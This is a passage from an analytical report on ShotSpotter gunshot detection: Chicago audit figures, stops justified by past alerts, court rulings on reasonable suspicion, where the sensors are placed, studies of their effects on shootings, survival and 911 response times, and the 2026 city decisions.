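Departments also differ in how much officers do once they arrive. *Thinking Through the ShotSpotter Debate* (VerBruggen, 2025), a report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, describes three levels of response that the researchers Lawrence and Novak identified. At the lowest level, officers take a quick look for victims, armed people or anyone running away. At the middle level, they get out of the car, search thoroughly and leave contact cards for witnesses. At the highest level, departments also trace guns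 and match shell casings to other crimes.

### What Chicago's records show

The Chicago Office of Inspector General examined all 50,176 alerts that brought a police response between January 1, 2020, and May 31, 2021, about 97 a day. Officers recorded evidence of a gun-related crime after 4,556 of them (9.1% of the total, or 10.9% of the 41,830 with a recorded outcome). The most common outcome code was the catch-all "Other Police Service," which officers used 29,480 times.

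The 9.1% is a kind of confirmation rate and, like New York's 13%, can miss real gunfire that leaves no evidence. Deborah Witzburg, who oversaw the study, told Reason that it was about "operational value," not technological accuracy (*Chicago Audit Finds ShotSpotter Alerts Rarely Lead to Evidence of Gun Crimes*).

The figure may also overstate confirmed shootings, because about 1,000 of the 4,556 cases were for unlawful use or possession of a gun. If a firework set off an alert and officers then found a man nearby with an illegal pistol, the alert would count as having led to evidence of a gun crime.

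Officers must file a report whenever they stop someone to investigate. The auditors matched these reports to alerts by event number and found that 1,056 alerts, or 2.1%, were followed by at least one stop. Officers stopped 1,740 people after these alerts, and as many as seven after a single alert.

| What officers recorded at least once | Alerts | Share of the 1,056 alerts with a stop |
|---|---|---|
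| Pat-down | 825 | 78% |
| Search | 342 | 32% |
| Arrest | 244 | 23% |
| Gun recovered | 152 | 14% |

So the typical response didn't involve stopping anyone, at least on paper. When officers did stop someone, they usually patted somebody down, and about one time in seven they recovered a gun. That is a substantial number of guns, but it is only one for every 330 alerts. (Officers may have found other guns without stopping anyone.)

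An alert could lead to an arrest for something other than gunfire. In one report, officers responding to an alert for a single round saw a man walk out from the side of a building. They noticed bulges in his pockets, patted him down, and found an open can of alcohol and a crack pipe. They then searched him and arrested him for a small amount of suspected crack cocaine. Their account mentions no gun and no evidence that he had fired one.

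The true number of stops was higher than 1,740. Another 1,366 stop reports mentioned ShotSpotter but had event numbers that didn't match any alert. The auditors read 72 of these, one chosen at random per quarter from each of the 12 districts with sensors. In 13, the officer gave a specific alert as the reason for the stop, which suggests about 250 more such stops among the 1,366.

### When past alerts become a reason for suspicion

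In ten of the 72 reports, officers who weren't responding to a particular alert cited the general frequency of alerts in the area as a reason to stop someone, or to pat down someone they had stopped. The auditors had not set out to measure this.

To stop a person briefly, US police need "reasonable suspicion," meaning specific facts that suggest the person has committed or is about to commit a crime. The Chicago Office of Inspector General printed three of the ten reports in full:

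- Officers on patrol cited "multiple bonafide Shot Spotter events in the area," along with a gang conflict. A man looked at them, grabbed his waistband and ran into a house. He came out again, fled, and threw a loaded gun onto a roof. This was the only one of the ten stops that the auditors could connect to an arrest.
- Officers in an area "known for its high volume of Shot Spotter notifications" saw a car parked more than 12 inches from the curb. They shone a spotlight on the passenger, who adjusted his waistband and bent forward. An officer noticed that his hands were trembling and patted him down, but found no weapon. A search of the car turned up an open bottle of cognac, and the passenger left with a warning.
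- A man crossing the street gave officers the middle finger and shouted obscenities at them. They noticed something heavy in the front pocket of his hoodie and reasoned that it might be a gun, partly because of "many Shot Spotter alerts." They found no weapon.

In these reports, police treated alerts as a sign that the neighborhood was dangerous, and therefore that a person in it was more likely to be armed. They did not tie the alerts to any particular event, although an alert is supposed to mean that a gun may have just gone off at a certain place.

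If the 72 reports are representative, officers wrote about 190 reports like these in 17 months. The sample is small, so the number could plausibly be between roughly 100 and 320. The search also missed any reports by officers who had past alerts in mind but wrote only "high crime area."

In *The Unexpected Consequences of Automation in Policing*, Joh (2022), a law professor at the University of California, Davis, argues that this finding got too little attention. She draws on research about autopilots. Designers had expected automation to take over some of a pilot's tasks and leave the rest of the job unchanged, an assumption researchers call the "substitution myth." In practice, autopilots created new tasks and changed how pilots flew. Similarly, ShotSpotter was supposed to detect gunfire in place of people on the street, but it also gave officers a new shortcut for judging whom to suspect.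 Officers had no directive to use it this way, and none specifying how many alerts over what period would make a place suspicious.

A count of past alerts is weak evidence about a person. The count includes false alerts, and officers in Chicago recorded evidence of a gun crime after only about one alert in 11. It also depends on where the sensors are, since a block without them has no alerts however many shots people fire there. And it applies equally to everyone on the block. Two police districts on the South Side had 11,903 alerts during the study, or about 23 a day between them, so an officer there could truthfully cite "frequent alerts" in many stops.

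The count could even feed on itself, because ShotSpotter's classifier takes recent incidents nearby into account.

Still, the reports can't show that ShotSpotter caused these stops. Police were calling places "high crime areas" long before they had the sensors, and each of the three reports also describes something the person did. The officers might have made the same stops anyway and mentioned the alerts only to strengthen their reports. The Chicago Office of Inspector General concluded only that "at least some officers, at least some of the time" relied on alerts in this way.

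Citing past alerts to justify a stop matters even if it changes only the paperwork, because a reference to sensor data seems more objective than an officer's opinion of a neighborhood. Joh accepts that repeated alerts might justify some suspicion on a block where police had repeatedly confirmed gun violence. A department could hold officers to that standard by requiring them to state how many alerts there were within a few blocks over the past month and how many led to evidence. Chicago could also check whether officers kept making the same stops after it turned the sensors off, and went back to writing "high crime area" in their reports. If so, the alerts had probably changed their wording more than their behavior.

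### Stops after alerts and after 911 calls

*I studied ShotSpotter in Chicago and Kansas City* (Piza, 2024) reports a finding that seems to contradict Joh. Piza, a criminologist, and colleagues examined whether stops and arrests in Chicago clustered in place and time around gunshot alerts and around 911 calls about gunfire. Enforcement followed both at similar levels. The pattern was also much the same across racial groups in most comparisons, so the alerts didn't appear to add racial disparities beyond those in the ordinary police response to gunfire.

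Both findings can be true, because they concern different stops. If an officer pats someone down because of alerts over the past month, the stop may not come soon after any one of them. A method based on stops made soon after an alert would miss it or count it as part of the background rate of stops.

Piza's finding also concerns how much enforcement tends to follow an alert, so it doesn't account for changes in the number of alerts. A 2020 study of St. Louis, cited by the Chicago Office of Inspector General, found that police responses to reported gunshots rose by 80% after the city installed ShotSpotter. If officers made as many stops per response as before, the number of these stops would also rise by 80%.

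The increase in arrests is probably much smaller than that. VerBruggen reports that Chicago had more than 33,000 alerts from January to September 2024, about a quarter of which had a matching 911 call. Alerts with a call accounted for about 400 of the roughly 500 arrests, or about one arrest for every 20 alerts. The rate for alerts without a call was about one in 250, so they sent police to many more places but added relatively few arrests. These figures don't include people whom officers stopped, searched and let go.

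Officers also stayed at the scene longer after alerts than after 911 calls, according to Northeastern University, where Piza works. That may help them find shell casings, but it also gives them more time to encounter people who had nothing to do with the noise.

### Two shootings by police

A little after 2:30 a.m. on March 29, 2021, ShotSpotter and a 911 caller both reported gunfire in Chicago. Officers arrived within minutes and found 13-year-old Adam Toledo with an older friend. As VerBruggen recounts, one officer chased Toledo into an alley. Toledo slowed, turned, threw a gun behind a fence and raised his hands. The officer shot and killed him less than a second after he was clearly holding the gun. Prosecutors charged the friend over the original gunfire, but he was not convicted. They didn't charge the officer, though police officials sought to discipline him.

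The alert that preceded Toledo's death was correct. The 911 call would probably have brought officers anyway, but the alert may have brought them sooner. Piza found that alerts in Kansas City came an average of 93 seconds before the first 911 call, and Toledo might have been gone if the officers had arrived that much later. The system is meant to get officers to the scene while the people involved are still there, which also makes a confrontation with an armed person more likely.

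VerBruggen argues that the technology only provides information and "does not dictate how police respond." That is true of the officer's decision to fire, but less true of the response as a whole, because Chicago's rules called for an urgent dispatch and a search for suspects after every alert.

In the second case, the ACLU's *Commonwealth v. Foster Amicus Brief* (2024) cites an EFF article about police who responded to a ShotSpotter alert and shot at a child who was lighting fireworks. If the fireworks set off the alert, it played a much larger role in this shooting than the alert in Toledo's case did in his death, because it sent officers looking for a gunman where there was none. It could also have made the officers more likely to mistake further fireworks for gunshots, since a child with fireworks will probably set off more and the officers were already expecting gunfire.

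The alert still didn't make anyone shoot. Officers who waited behind cover until they could see the source of the noise would have had a better chance of recognizing fireworks. Training could stress this, and dispatchers could remind officers that an alert is unconfirmed, especially around holidays.

### When courts let an alert support a stop

US courts have generally let police count an alert toward reasonable suspicion when other facts point to the person they stopped. A federal appeals court first considered the issue in a case from Peoria, Illinois. At 4:40 a.m. on July 29, 2018, ShotSpotter reported two gunshots on North Ellis Street, and a second alert soon reported three more. A dispatcher told officers that several cars were leaving and that a man had run away on foot. About five and a half minutes after the first alert, Officer Travis Ellefritz saw a car coming from the direction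 of the shots. It was the only moving car on the street, and he stopped it with his gun drawn.

The passenger, Terrill Rickmon, had been shot in the leg. The officer found a handgun under Rickmon's seat, and because Rickmon had a felony record, he went to prison for possessing it. Ellefritz testified that he'd had no reason to think this particular car contained weapons. The alert had correctly brought police to a shooting, but it could not show whether the people in the car were attackers, victims or witnesses.

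Judge Flaum's majority opinion in *United States v. Rickmon* (2020) upheld the stop. He compared ShotSpotter to an anonymous tipster and doubted that a single alert would be enough to justify a stop. He relied on the 911 reports, the danger of gunfire, the short time and distance, the empty street, and the officer's experience of similar calls on those blocks. Chief Judge Diane Wood dissented, finding too little to justify suspicion, according to *Gunfire-Locating Tech Not Enough for Police to Stop Vehicle*, a notice from Quarles & Brady, the law firm that represented Rickmon.

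The tipster comparison is reasonable, but tipsters often describe a person or a car, and an alert describes only a sound and a place. How much suspicion it casts on someone therefore depends on who else is around. Roughly,

$$P(\text{this person fired}) \approx \frac{\text{precision} \times s}{n}$$

where *s* is the chance that the shooter is still in view if the alert is right, and *n* is the number of people in view, all equally suspicious. Suppose that 60% of alerts are right and that the shooter is still in view half the time. The chance is 30% for a person alone on the street, but only 1.5% for each person in a crowd of 20. Courts don't put a number on reasonable suspicion, but Flaum's opinion describes it as considerably less than "more likely than not," so 30% might well be enough.

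If only 13% of alerts were right, the lone person's chance would fall to 6.5%. A court should therefore want to know how often alerts are wrong, but the court in the Peoria case had no record of this. It left open whether ShotSpotter was reliable because the 911 calls supported the alerts. The calls added evidence that the microphones couldn't provide, because callers described people leaving.

Later rulings have mostly followed the same approach. In 2022, Wisconsin's highest court upheld the stop of a man named Nimmer. Officers had arrived within a minute of an alert and seen him, alone, moving as if to hide a handgun, according to the legal blog post *ShotSpotter alert and furtive movements within 60 seconds of alert is RS*. Three justices reasoned that police need less evidence when the suspected crime is more serious, but three others stressed that the alert deserved no special weight,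 according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW addresses use of ShotSpotter alert in assessing reasonableness of Terry stop* (2022).

A Massachusetts appeals court went further that year. Joh reports that the court treated alerts as signs of "potential" gunshots, so how reliably they detected actual gunshots didn't matter much. This reasoning is hard to accept, because if most alerts came from fireworks, an alert would be a much weaker reason to suspect anyone nearby of shooting.

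The most recent major ruling, *Commonwealth v. Foster*, came from Pennsylvania's Supreme Court on May 19, 2026. Pittsburgh police had stopped Jamar Foster's car at about 2 a.m. in September 2019, after ShotSpotter alerts in a residential neighborhood. Dougherty (2026) wrote for the majority that the factors together justified the stop, though no single one might be enough. The court was sharply divided, according to Pennsylvania Capital-Star's *PA Supreme Court rules in case centered on controversial gunshot surveillance system* (2026). Wecht (2026) dissented and rejected the "legal fiction" that a neighborhood's "high crime" character should count toward suspicion. That objection would apply equally to a neighborhood's history of alerts.

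Foster's arrest after the stop violated his parole on an older conviction, and his lawyer told TribLive that he went back to prison for nearly two years.

None of these rulings lets police stop someone solely because the area has had many alerts. But the US Supreme Court held in 2000 that a "high crime area" can be one factor among several, and Joh expects judges to treat past alerts similarly. Judges may seldom have to decide, because they usually review a stop when a defendant wants to exclude evidence that police found, and nine of the ten Chicago stops that cited past alerts led to no known arrest. The man with the heavy hoodie pocket had no criminal case in which to challenge his pat-down.

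### Where the sensors are

People in neighborhoods with sensors are more exposed to all of this, and they are disproportionately Black or Latino. In 2024 Wired obtained the leaked locations of more than 25,000 ShotSpotter sensors. It found that nearly 70% of people living in a census block group with at least one sensor were Black or Latino, according to VerBruggen's summary. In Chicago, the MacArthur Justice Center, a legal advocacy group, found that the sensors covered the 12 police districts with the highest proportions of Black and Latino residents.

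Police reply that they put sensors where shootings happen. Ramjee and Wong report that police in Detroit, where the system covers about a third of the city, chose the neighborhoods they considered most likely to have gun violence. VerBruggen points out that Black Americans died in gun homicides at 13 times the rate of white Americans from 2018 to 2023, so even a city that ignored race would put many sensors in Black neighborhoods. VerBruggen also mapped gun violence and sensors in Chicago, New York and Miami and found that the two overlapped closely. New York's comptroller, a critic of ShotSpotter, also found that sensors generally went to the areas with the most confirmed shootings.

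This is good evidence that shootings largely explain where the sensors were placed, but it doesn't rule out some influence of race. VerBruggen compared the maps by eye, and the maps of Black population overlapped substantially with those of shootings and sensors. Piza found that Chicago's covered area had about twice the nonwhite population of the rest of the city, and gun crime rates up to 1.5 times as high. A better test would compare neighborhoods with similar numbers of shootings to see whether those with more Black residents were more likely to get sensors.

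Even fair placement would distribute false alarms unequally. If two families set off the same fireworks and only one lives among sensors, an alert can send police only to that family's street. Each visit may be brief and polite, but over a year people in the covered neighborhood will have more encounters with police who expect a gunman, and the neighborhood will accumulate a record of alerts that officers can cite in later stops.

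Those residents also have the most to gain if the sensors help police save lives or solve shootings. Joh describes a Justice Department investigation in which people in Chicago's mostly Black and Hispanic neighborhoods complained that police stopped them constantly but did little to solve murders. Gunshot sensors could help police solve more murders but could also lead to more stops.

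## Whether gunshot alerts make people safer

Cities buy gunshot sensors hoping that police will reach gunfire sooner, detectives will get more guns and shell casings, and fewer people will be shot. There is decent evidence for the first two, but little evidence that fewer people are shot.

Faster police arrivals and more recovered shell casings don't necessarily reduce shootings. An alert goes out after the shots are fired, so an officer who arrives a minute and a half sooner can't prevent them. Arriving sooner prevents a later shooting only if the officer catches someone who would have fired again, and a shell casing prevents one only if it leads detectives to such a person. Sensors could also deter people from shooting, but only if those people know about the sensors and expect to get caught.

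Gunshot detection is the only one of these technologies that researchers have studied well enough to judge its effect on violence. Cities usually install the sensors in only some neighborhoods, and the areas with and without them both have enough shootings to compare. The covered part of Kansas City, Missouri, had about 500 shootings in seven years. A school district with scanners or gun-detecting cameras may go decades without a shooting, so its records would be much the same whether or not the devices worked.

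### Reaching the scene sooner

In Kansas City, alerts came about 93 seconds before 911 calls. *The Impact of Gunshot Detection Technology on Gun Violence* (Piza, Mohler and colleagues, 2024), a federally funded study of Kansas City and Chicago, used GPS records from patrol cars to measure the time between a car's coming within 500 meters of the reported location and its stopping there. In Kansas City, this time averaged 267 seconds for alerts and 391 seconds for 911 calls about shots. In Chicago, the averages were 139 and 149 seconds.

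This measure leaves out most of the drive, so it mainly reflects how long officers spent looking for the right spot. An alert gives them a point on a map, while a caller may know only roughly where the noise came from. Officers in Kansas City also stopped closer to the reported location after alerts, at an average of 36 meters away, compared with 55 meters after calls. But the location given by an alert or a caller isn't necessarily where someone fired.

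SoundThinking's *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures* lists results from other cities. In Camden, New Jersey, the average response took 3.7 minutes with ShotSpotter and 5.4 without it. In Durham, the median response time in the pilot area improved by about 1.2 minutes more than in the rest of the city. The company picked these studies, but they come from several independent teams and mostly agree, although researchers found no difference in response times in Detroit. An alert probably gets police to gunfire a minute or two sooner than a call would, and it can get them there when nobody calls.

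### More evidence in Kansas City, but no fewer shootings

Kansas City installed ShotSpotter over about 3.5 square miles in 2012 and never changed the covered area, which makes it a good place to look for long-term effects. It is hard to estimate what would have happened there without the sensors. Police chose the area for its gun violence, so the rest of the city is not a fair comparison.

Piza and colleagues built a comparison area out of streets elsewhere in the city. They gave each street a weight, so that the weighted total matched the covered area on its earlier shootings, arrests, poverty, cameras and other features. The estimated effect is then

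$$\text{effect} = \sum_{\text{covered}} Y_j - \sum_{\text{other}} w_j Y_j$$

where *Y<sub>j</sub>* is the number of incidents on street *j* after the installation and *w<sub>j</sub>* is the street's weight. To see how large a difference could arise by chance, they repeated the calculation 250 times with streets that had no sensors standing in for the covered ones.

These are the totals through the end of 2019:

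| | Covered area | Comparison area | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ballistic evidence collected | 476 | 365 | +30% | +7% to +59% |
| Guns recovered | 1,939 | 1,744 | +11% | 0% to +24% |
| 911 calls about shots | 5,665 | 7,286 | −22% | −29% to −14% |
| Fatal shootings | 107 | 108 | −1% | −26% to +31% |
| Non-fatal shootings | 389 | 395 | −1% | −24% to +15% |
| Gun assaults and robberies | 1,768 | 1,784 | −1% | −10% to +8% |

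Police collected clearly more ballistic evidence (casings and bullets), but the numbers of people shot were almost identical.

The intervals are wide, however, ranging from nearly a quarter fewer non-fatal shootings than expected in the covered area to 15% more. The covered area also produced 111 more pieces of ballistic evidence than expected, or about 15 a year. If one in ten of them had led police to someone who would otherwise have shot another person that year, the sensors would have prevented one or two shootings a year out of roughly 70. That effect would be too small for a study of this size to detect, but it might well be worth the cost, which the study put at no more than $315,000 a year.

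Even the extra evidence may not all be due to the sensors. Ballistic evidence also rose by 30% in the ring of streets just outside the covered area, beyond the sensors' usual range. Piza and colleagues interpret this as the sensors' benefit spreading to nearby streets. But the gap in that ring opened around 2015, a year after Kansas City set up a center for investigating gun crimes, which may have concentrated on this part of the city.

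The drop in 911 calls is also ambiguous. There may have been less gunfire, but then shootings should probably have fallen too. People may also have stopped calling because they expected the sensors to alert police.

The matching may also be flawed. The study describes the two areas as perfectly matched, but its figures show 1,091 earlier gun assaults and robberies in the covered area and 460 in the comparison area. This may be a misprint, but if it isn't, the result for those crimes means little.

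### Two analyses of Chicago

Chicago first tried ShotSpotter on about three square miles in 2012, then extended it to much of the city in 2017 and 2018. Piza and colleagues analyzed each phase of this rollout separately, using the same street-by-street method as in Kansas City, and averaged the results. Per phase, the areas with sensors had an average of 15.6 more fatal shootings and 77.5 more non-fatal shootings than their comparison areas. Police also recovered about 100 more guns in the areas with sensors, but this difference could have been due to chance.

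It is hard to see how microphones could have caused those shootings, so a poor comparison is a better explanation. Chicago put sensors in its most violent districts first, after a surge in gun violence in 2016. By the end, the sensors covered more than half of the city's streets, which left few similar streets for comparison.

The team later reanalyzed the rollout by police district instead of by street. This time it found no effect on fatal shootings, non-fatal shootings or other gun crimes, but police recovered about 11% more guns than expected. Piza has since said that in both cities police recovered more guns, but the sensors had no effect on gun violence or on the share of cases that police solved.

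The second analysis is more believable, mainly because its results are more plausible. But two careful analyses of the same rollout gave quite different answers, so the result depends heavily on the choice of comparison, and the 11% figure is uncertain. Some phases had fewer guns recovered than expected, and police may have been pursuing guns harder in certain districts for other reasons.

The lack of an effect on solved cases matters because solving shootings is the most plausible way for extra evidence to make people safer. If collecting more casings doesn't lead to more arrests for shootings, it is unlikely to prevent many shootings.

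### A smaller city where shootings fell

In *Shootings, seizures, and speed*, Boehme, Olson and colleagues (2025) studied Columbia, South Carolina, a mid-sized state capital. They compared weekly figures from areas with and without sensors, before and after installation. Non-fatal shootings fell in the covered areas relative to the others. Police also seized more guns, and they recovered guns faster in cases with no victim or property damage. Fatal shootings did not change, nor did the time police took to recover a gun when somebody had been hit.

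This is an exception to the findings from larger cities, perhaps partly because a smaller department has more time to follow up each alert. But it is difficult to credit the sensors alone. According to the Municipal Association of SC's *Proactive Strategies Drive Down Gun Violence*, fatal and non-fatal shootings in Columbia fell by 40% in 2024, after the police changed their priorities, strategy, technology and partnerships together. Boehme and colleagues' method would credit the sensors with the effects of any other efforts the department aimed at the same neighborhoods. One of the four researchers, Cannon Fulmer, is a crime analyst for the department, which helps explain the good data but also means the study wasn't fully independent.

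Winston-Salem, North Carolina, is another exception. SoundThinking cites an evaluation there that found 24% fewer aggravated assaults and homicides in the covered area, and savings of $15 to $25 for every dollar spent. Nearly all of those savings depend on whether the sensors caused the drop. Both cities used sensors on a much smaller scale than Chicago, so they may work better when a city covers only its worst few blocks and has enough officers to search them properly.

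### Whether faster help saves lives

Gunshot sensors could save lives even if they don't prevent shootings. A person with a severed artery can bleed to death in minutes, and ambulance crews often have to wait for police to make the scene safe. Police who arrive sooner can apply a tourniquet, let the ambulance in, or drive the victim to a hospital themselves. In Kansas City, 93 seconds is nearly 12% of the typical time for police and an ambulance to respond and the ambulance to reach a trauma center.

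The best evidence that gunshot alerts make people safer is a University of Chicago Crime Lab analysis, described in the lab's Chicago Tribune op-ed *Researchers* (2024). The Crime Lab compared shootings on either side of the boundaries between police districts with ShotSpotter and districts without it. This is a much fairer comparison than one between whole districts, because people a few blocks apart tend to live in similar conditions. A Tribune editorial carried by the Star Tribune reports that after ShotSpotter went live, the share of victims who died was about 4 percentage points lower on the side with sensors. About 17% of victims died overall, so this would be a drop of nearly a quarter.

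The sensor districts had 2,124 shootings in 2023, and 4% of that is 85. The Crime Lab put the chance that ShotSpotter saves about 85 lives a year at roughly three in four, according to the same ArcaMax editorial. SoundThinking repeats the 85 lives in its main text but gives the odds only in an appendix.

Three in four is a fairly weak result by the usual research standards. On a generous reading, it means a difference this large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time if the sensors did nothing. The 95% interval would then run from about 3 points more deaths to 11 points fewer. An expected saving of dozens of lives is still a serious argument for the system, even if it is far from certain. It would be strange to require 95% certainty before buying something that may stop people from bleeding to death.

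The death rate could also fall without any lives being saved if alerts led police to more people with minor wounds, because more survivors would be counted. But to lower the rate from 17% to 13% this way, police would have to find about 31 additional survivors for every 100 victims already counted. That seems like too many, since most people with gunshot wounds go to a hospital.

Kansas City's figures don't show the same benefit. About 21.6% of shootings in the covered area were fatal, compared with 21.5% in the comparison area. This is evidence against a large effect, but with only about 500 shootings, chance could easily hide a difference of 4 points. The shutdown in Chicago now allows a better test. Researchers could use the Crime Lab's published code to check whether the death rate rose on the side of each boundary that lost its sensors.

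### How alerts slow the response to other calls

Officers searching for shell casings after an alert can't answer other calls. Topper and Ferrazares (2026), in *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology*, measured the effect in Chicago. After a district got ShotSpotter, dispatchers took 22% longer to send an officer to 911 calls unrelated to gunfire. Officers took 13% longer to arrive, and the chance that a call led to an arrest fell by 9%.

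Twelve of Chicago's 22 police districts got ShotSpotter at different times, so the researchers could compare the change in response times in a district that had just got sensors with the change over the same period in districts that hadn't. Anything that slowed police across the whole city would affect both groups and cancel out. In Topper and Ferrazares's 2024 draft, officers normally set out about 5 minutes after an urgent call, known as Priority 1, and arrived about 13 minutes after it. With ShotSpotter, they set out about one minute later and arrived nearly two minutes later.

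Chicago gave alerts the same priority as these calls and sent the same officers. It received about 70 alerts a day. Officers spent around 20 minutes at the scene of each one, and in later years an average of 3.35 officers responded. The number of gunfire reports that needed an urgent response doubled. One would expect this increase if most gunfire goes unreported, as Carr and Doleac (2016) estimated from sensor data, but also if many of the alerts were false.

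City Journal's *A Weak Justification for Dropping ShotSpotter* (2026) questions whether alerts could matter this much. Chicago gets 30,000 to 50,000 Priority 1 calls a month, and in 2024 it had only 2,000 to 3,000 alerts without a matching call. The draft's figures seem to support this objection. A district with sensors had about six alerts a day, which would take about 7 officer-hours, while even the most thinly staffed district had 231 officer-hours on its worst day.

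But waiting times don't rise in proportion to the workload. In the simplest model of a queue, with one patrol car and calls arriving at random, the average wait is

$$W = S\,\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$$

where *S* is the average time a job takes and *ρ* is the share of the time that the car is busy. If the car is busy 80% of the time, the average wait is 4 times the length of a job. At 83% it is 4.9 times, or 22% longer. If the car were busy only 40% of the time, the same three points would add just a tenth as much waiting. Real districts have many cars, so these numbers are only illustrative, but a small amount of extra work can cause long delays when nearly everyone is already busy.

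Topper and Ferrazares found that the delays were larger on days with fewer officers and at times of day with more alerts. Neighboring districts without sensors didn't slow down, which makes sense because Chicago rarely sends officers across district lines.

The main weakness is again the comparison. Around the same time, Chicago was also introducing body cameras and opening new crime-analysis centers in many of the same districts. The results held up when the researchers accounted for both changes, but not consistently when they compared only districts that got sensors earlier with those that got them later. The finding therefore depends partly on the quieter districts that never got sensors being comparable to the violent ones that did. About 45% of the arrival times were also missing, although the dispatch times were complete.

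The loss of arrests could be substantial. Police made an arrest after about 3% of Priority 1 calls, and an average district had 73 such calls a day. Across 12 districts, a 9% drop would mean roughly 860 fewer arrests a year. Alerts without a matching 911 call led to only about 100 arrests from January to September 2024. The comparison is rough because the figures cover different years and different kinds of crime, but it suggests that the alerts may have prevented more arrests than they added. In an earlier draft, Topper and Ferrazares found an especially large drop, 14%, in arrests for domestic battery.

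The delays could also cause deaths. The 2024 draft found that police took nearly a minute longer to set out for calls that needed emergency medical help. Other people waiting for an ambulance may have lost some of the time gunshot victims gained. The Crime Lab's estimate includes only the gunshot victims.

A city could use microphones and still avoid these effects by hiring more officers, sending one car instead of two, or giving a lower priority to a single bang that nobody called about. VerBruggen recommends that departments focus on having enough staff before they decide whether the extra information is worth paying for.

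### What happened when Chicago turned the sensors off

If gunshot alerts slow police down, response times should improve when the alerts stop. Chicago turned its sensors off in September 2024, and the UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter* reports that response times for Priority 1 calls other than gunshots then improved by an average of 4.2 minutes in the areas that had used the sensors. Mayor Brandon Johnson, who had ended the contract, cited the analysis as proof that the city was doing what works.

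The 4.2 minutes comes from comparing the six months before the shutdown with the six months after. SoundThinking objects that this compares spring and summer with fall and winter, when police get fewer calls. It also points out that response times improved by about 2 minutes in areas that had never had sensors. Subtracting that citywide improvement leaves 2.2 minutes.

Both objections are right, and they are enough to rule out 4.2 minutes as the effect of the shutdown. But the company can't establish from a single year of monthly figures that the remaining difference is a seasonal pattern "Chicago sees every year." The figures don't fit that explanation very well either. The areas with sensors were 1.3 to 1.8 minutes slower than the others from April to June, but the gap practically disappeared in July and August, at the height of summer. The sensor areas became much faster only in December,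 three months after the shutdown. If the alerts had been delaying officers, one would expect an improvement sooner.

Comparing the same months in different years removes most seasonal effects. SoundThinking predicted that such a comparison would show an effect near zero. The Justice Project's site includes one for the first nine months of 2024 and 2025. Response times improved by 2.36 minutes in the areas that had lost their sensors and by 1.10 minutes elsewhere, a difference of about 1.3 minutes.

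That is less than a third of the headline figure but not far from the delay of nearly two minutes that Topper and Ferrazares found when the sensors were installed, so the two results partly support each other. But the Justice Project gives no margin of error, and crime was falling quickly. If urgent calls fell most in the violent areas that had used ShotSpotter, police there would have responded faster anyway.

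SoundThinking's complaint that the analysis leaves out gunshot calls is weaker. Leaving them out makes sense when testing whether alerts delayed the response to other emergencies. But it also means the 1.3 minutes can't show whether the shutdown was good overall, because people with gunshot wounds may now wait longer for help.

The Justice Project also reports that homicides fell by 32% and violent crime by 11% in the areas that used to have sensors. This is good evidence against predictions that violence would soar. It can't show that the sensors were useless, because murders have been falling at a similar rate nationwide, as City Journal points out. Even 85 additional deaths a year could go unnoticed during such a steep decline.

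### Detroit's records and the research reviews

Detroit is the latest large city with an outside study of its gunshot alerts. Two of the researchers, Divya Ramjee and Tian An Wong, described it in The Conversation (2026) while it was still under peer review. The team obtained police records on 5,853 alerts from the system's first two years. Police recovered at least one gun after 798 of the alerts (14%) and made an arrest after only two.

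Those numbers are odd together because police would normally arrest at least some of the people they take guns from. The records may have failed to link many arrests to the alerts that led to them. The police chief, Todd Bettison, has given much higher but conflicting totals for 2025, 78 arrests on one occasion and 256 on another. Wong doesn't think arrests are a good measure of success anyway, since what matters is whether they reduced gun violence.

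The study also found that 911 calls about gunshots fell by 47% in the covered areas, then returned to their earlier level after about a year. A lasting drop in gunfire would have kept calls down. Residents may have called less while the sensors were new and then started calling as often as before.

Buchanan quotes two research reviews from 2026. One found that the technology "has not resulted in consistent crime reduction," and the other reported "an absence of evidence" that it improves public safety. Both describe the studies on shootings fairly, but they don't prove that the sensors do nothing, especially since even a study as large as Kansas City's could miss a 10% reduction. Ramjee calls the evidence on survival "inconclusive at best."

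Together, the studies suggest that gunshot sensors are unlikely to greatly reduce shootings in a large city, though a small reduction is possible. A modest improvement in survival is more plausible and is the strongest reason to buy the system, but the evidence for it is thin, and the delays to other calls could cancel it out.

### What cities decided in 2026

Detroit's council voted 5–4 in June to renew its ShotSpotter contract for about $2.1 million, according to WRGA's *Detroit City Council narrowly votes to renew ShotSpotter gunshot detection contract* (2026). The police had asked for a nine-month extension while they considered other suppliers. Detroit's homicides had reached a 60-year low in 2025. Supporters could credit the sensors, but opponents could reply that homicides were also falling in cities without them.

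Phoenix was much less divided. In December its council voted 8–1 to spend up to $6.1 million over five years on a subscription to keep using its FireFLY sensors. The subscription does not add more sensors. Police Commander Gabriel Lopez told Buchanan that an internal evaluation found that response times in the targeted areas fell from 18 minutes to 12.

Six minutes is a large improvement, but a 12-minute response is still too slow to catch most shooters or to save someone who is bleeding heavily. The police had not yet given Buchanan their recent evaluations, so outsiders can't check what else changed in those areas. Lopez acknowledged that too many things affect crime to credit FireFLY with the recent drop. Arizona State University evaluated FireFLY in 2021, found only "preliminary support" for it, and asked for a more rigorous study. The city has now committed to five more years of the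 system, apparently without such a study.

Chicago's mayor and much of the city council have been fighting over a replacement for ShotSpotter since its shutdown. By June 2026 the search had stalled in the procurement department, and some of the mayor's allies were questioning whether the city needed gunshot detection at all, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Chicago's search for ShotSpotter replacement stalls amid delays from Procurement Department* (2026). In October the city's chief procurement officer announced a pilot program shortly before a council hearing about the delay. Hecke (2026) reports in *Facing City Council grilling, Johnson administration suddenly announces gunshot detection 'pilot'* that nobody from the administration came to the hearing and one alderman said the police had not been consulted.

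In November, Chicago voters overwhelmingly backed a referendum on bringing back gunshot detection, according to CBS News' *Chicago voters back return of gunshot detection technology*. On November 18, the city council gave the procurement officer 30 days to award a contract or explain the delay, Lum (2026) reports in *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement*. The city has also been changing its plans for the pilot.

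A well-designed pilot in Chicago could settle much of the disagreement. The city could pair districts with similar levels of gun violence and randomly choose which one in each pair gets sensors first. It could then compare how many people are shot, how many of them die, and how long other 911 callers wait. Last time, the most violent districts got the sensors first, and researchers have struggled since to find a fair comparison.

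## What this shows about autonomous systems that act on proxies

The detectors described so far leave the use of force to people. A guard searches the bag, and an officer decides whether to draw a gun. Autonomous systems, which act without a person approving each action, take over some or all of those decisions. Many also act on proxies, so the detectors' record is useful evidence about how autonomous systems can fail, but it doesn't cover every kind of failure.

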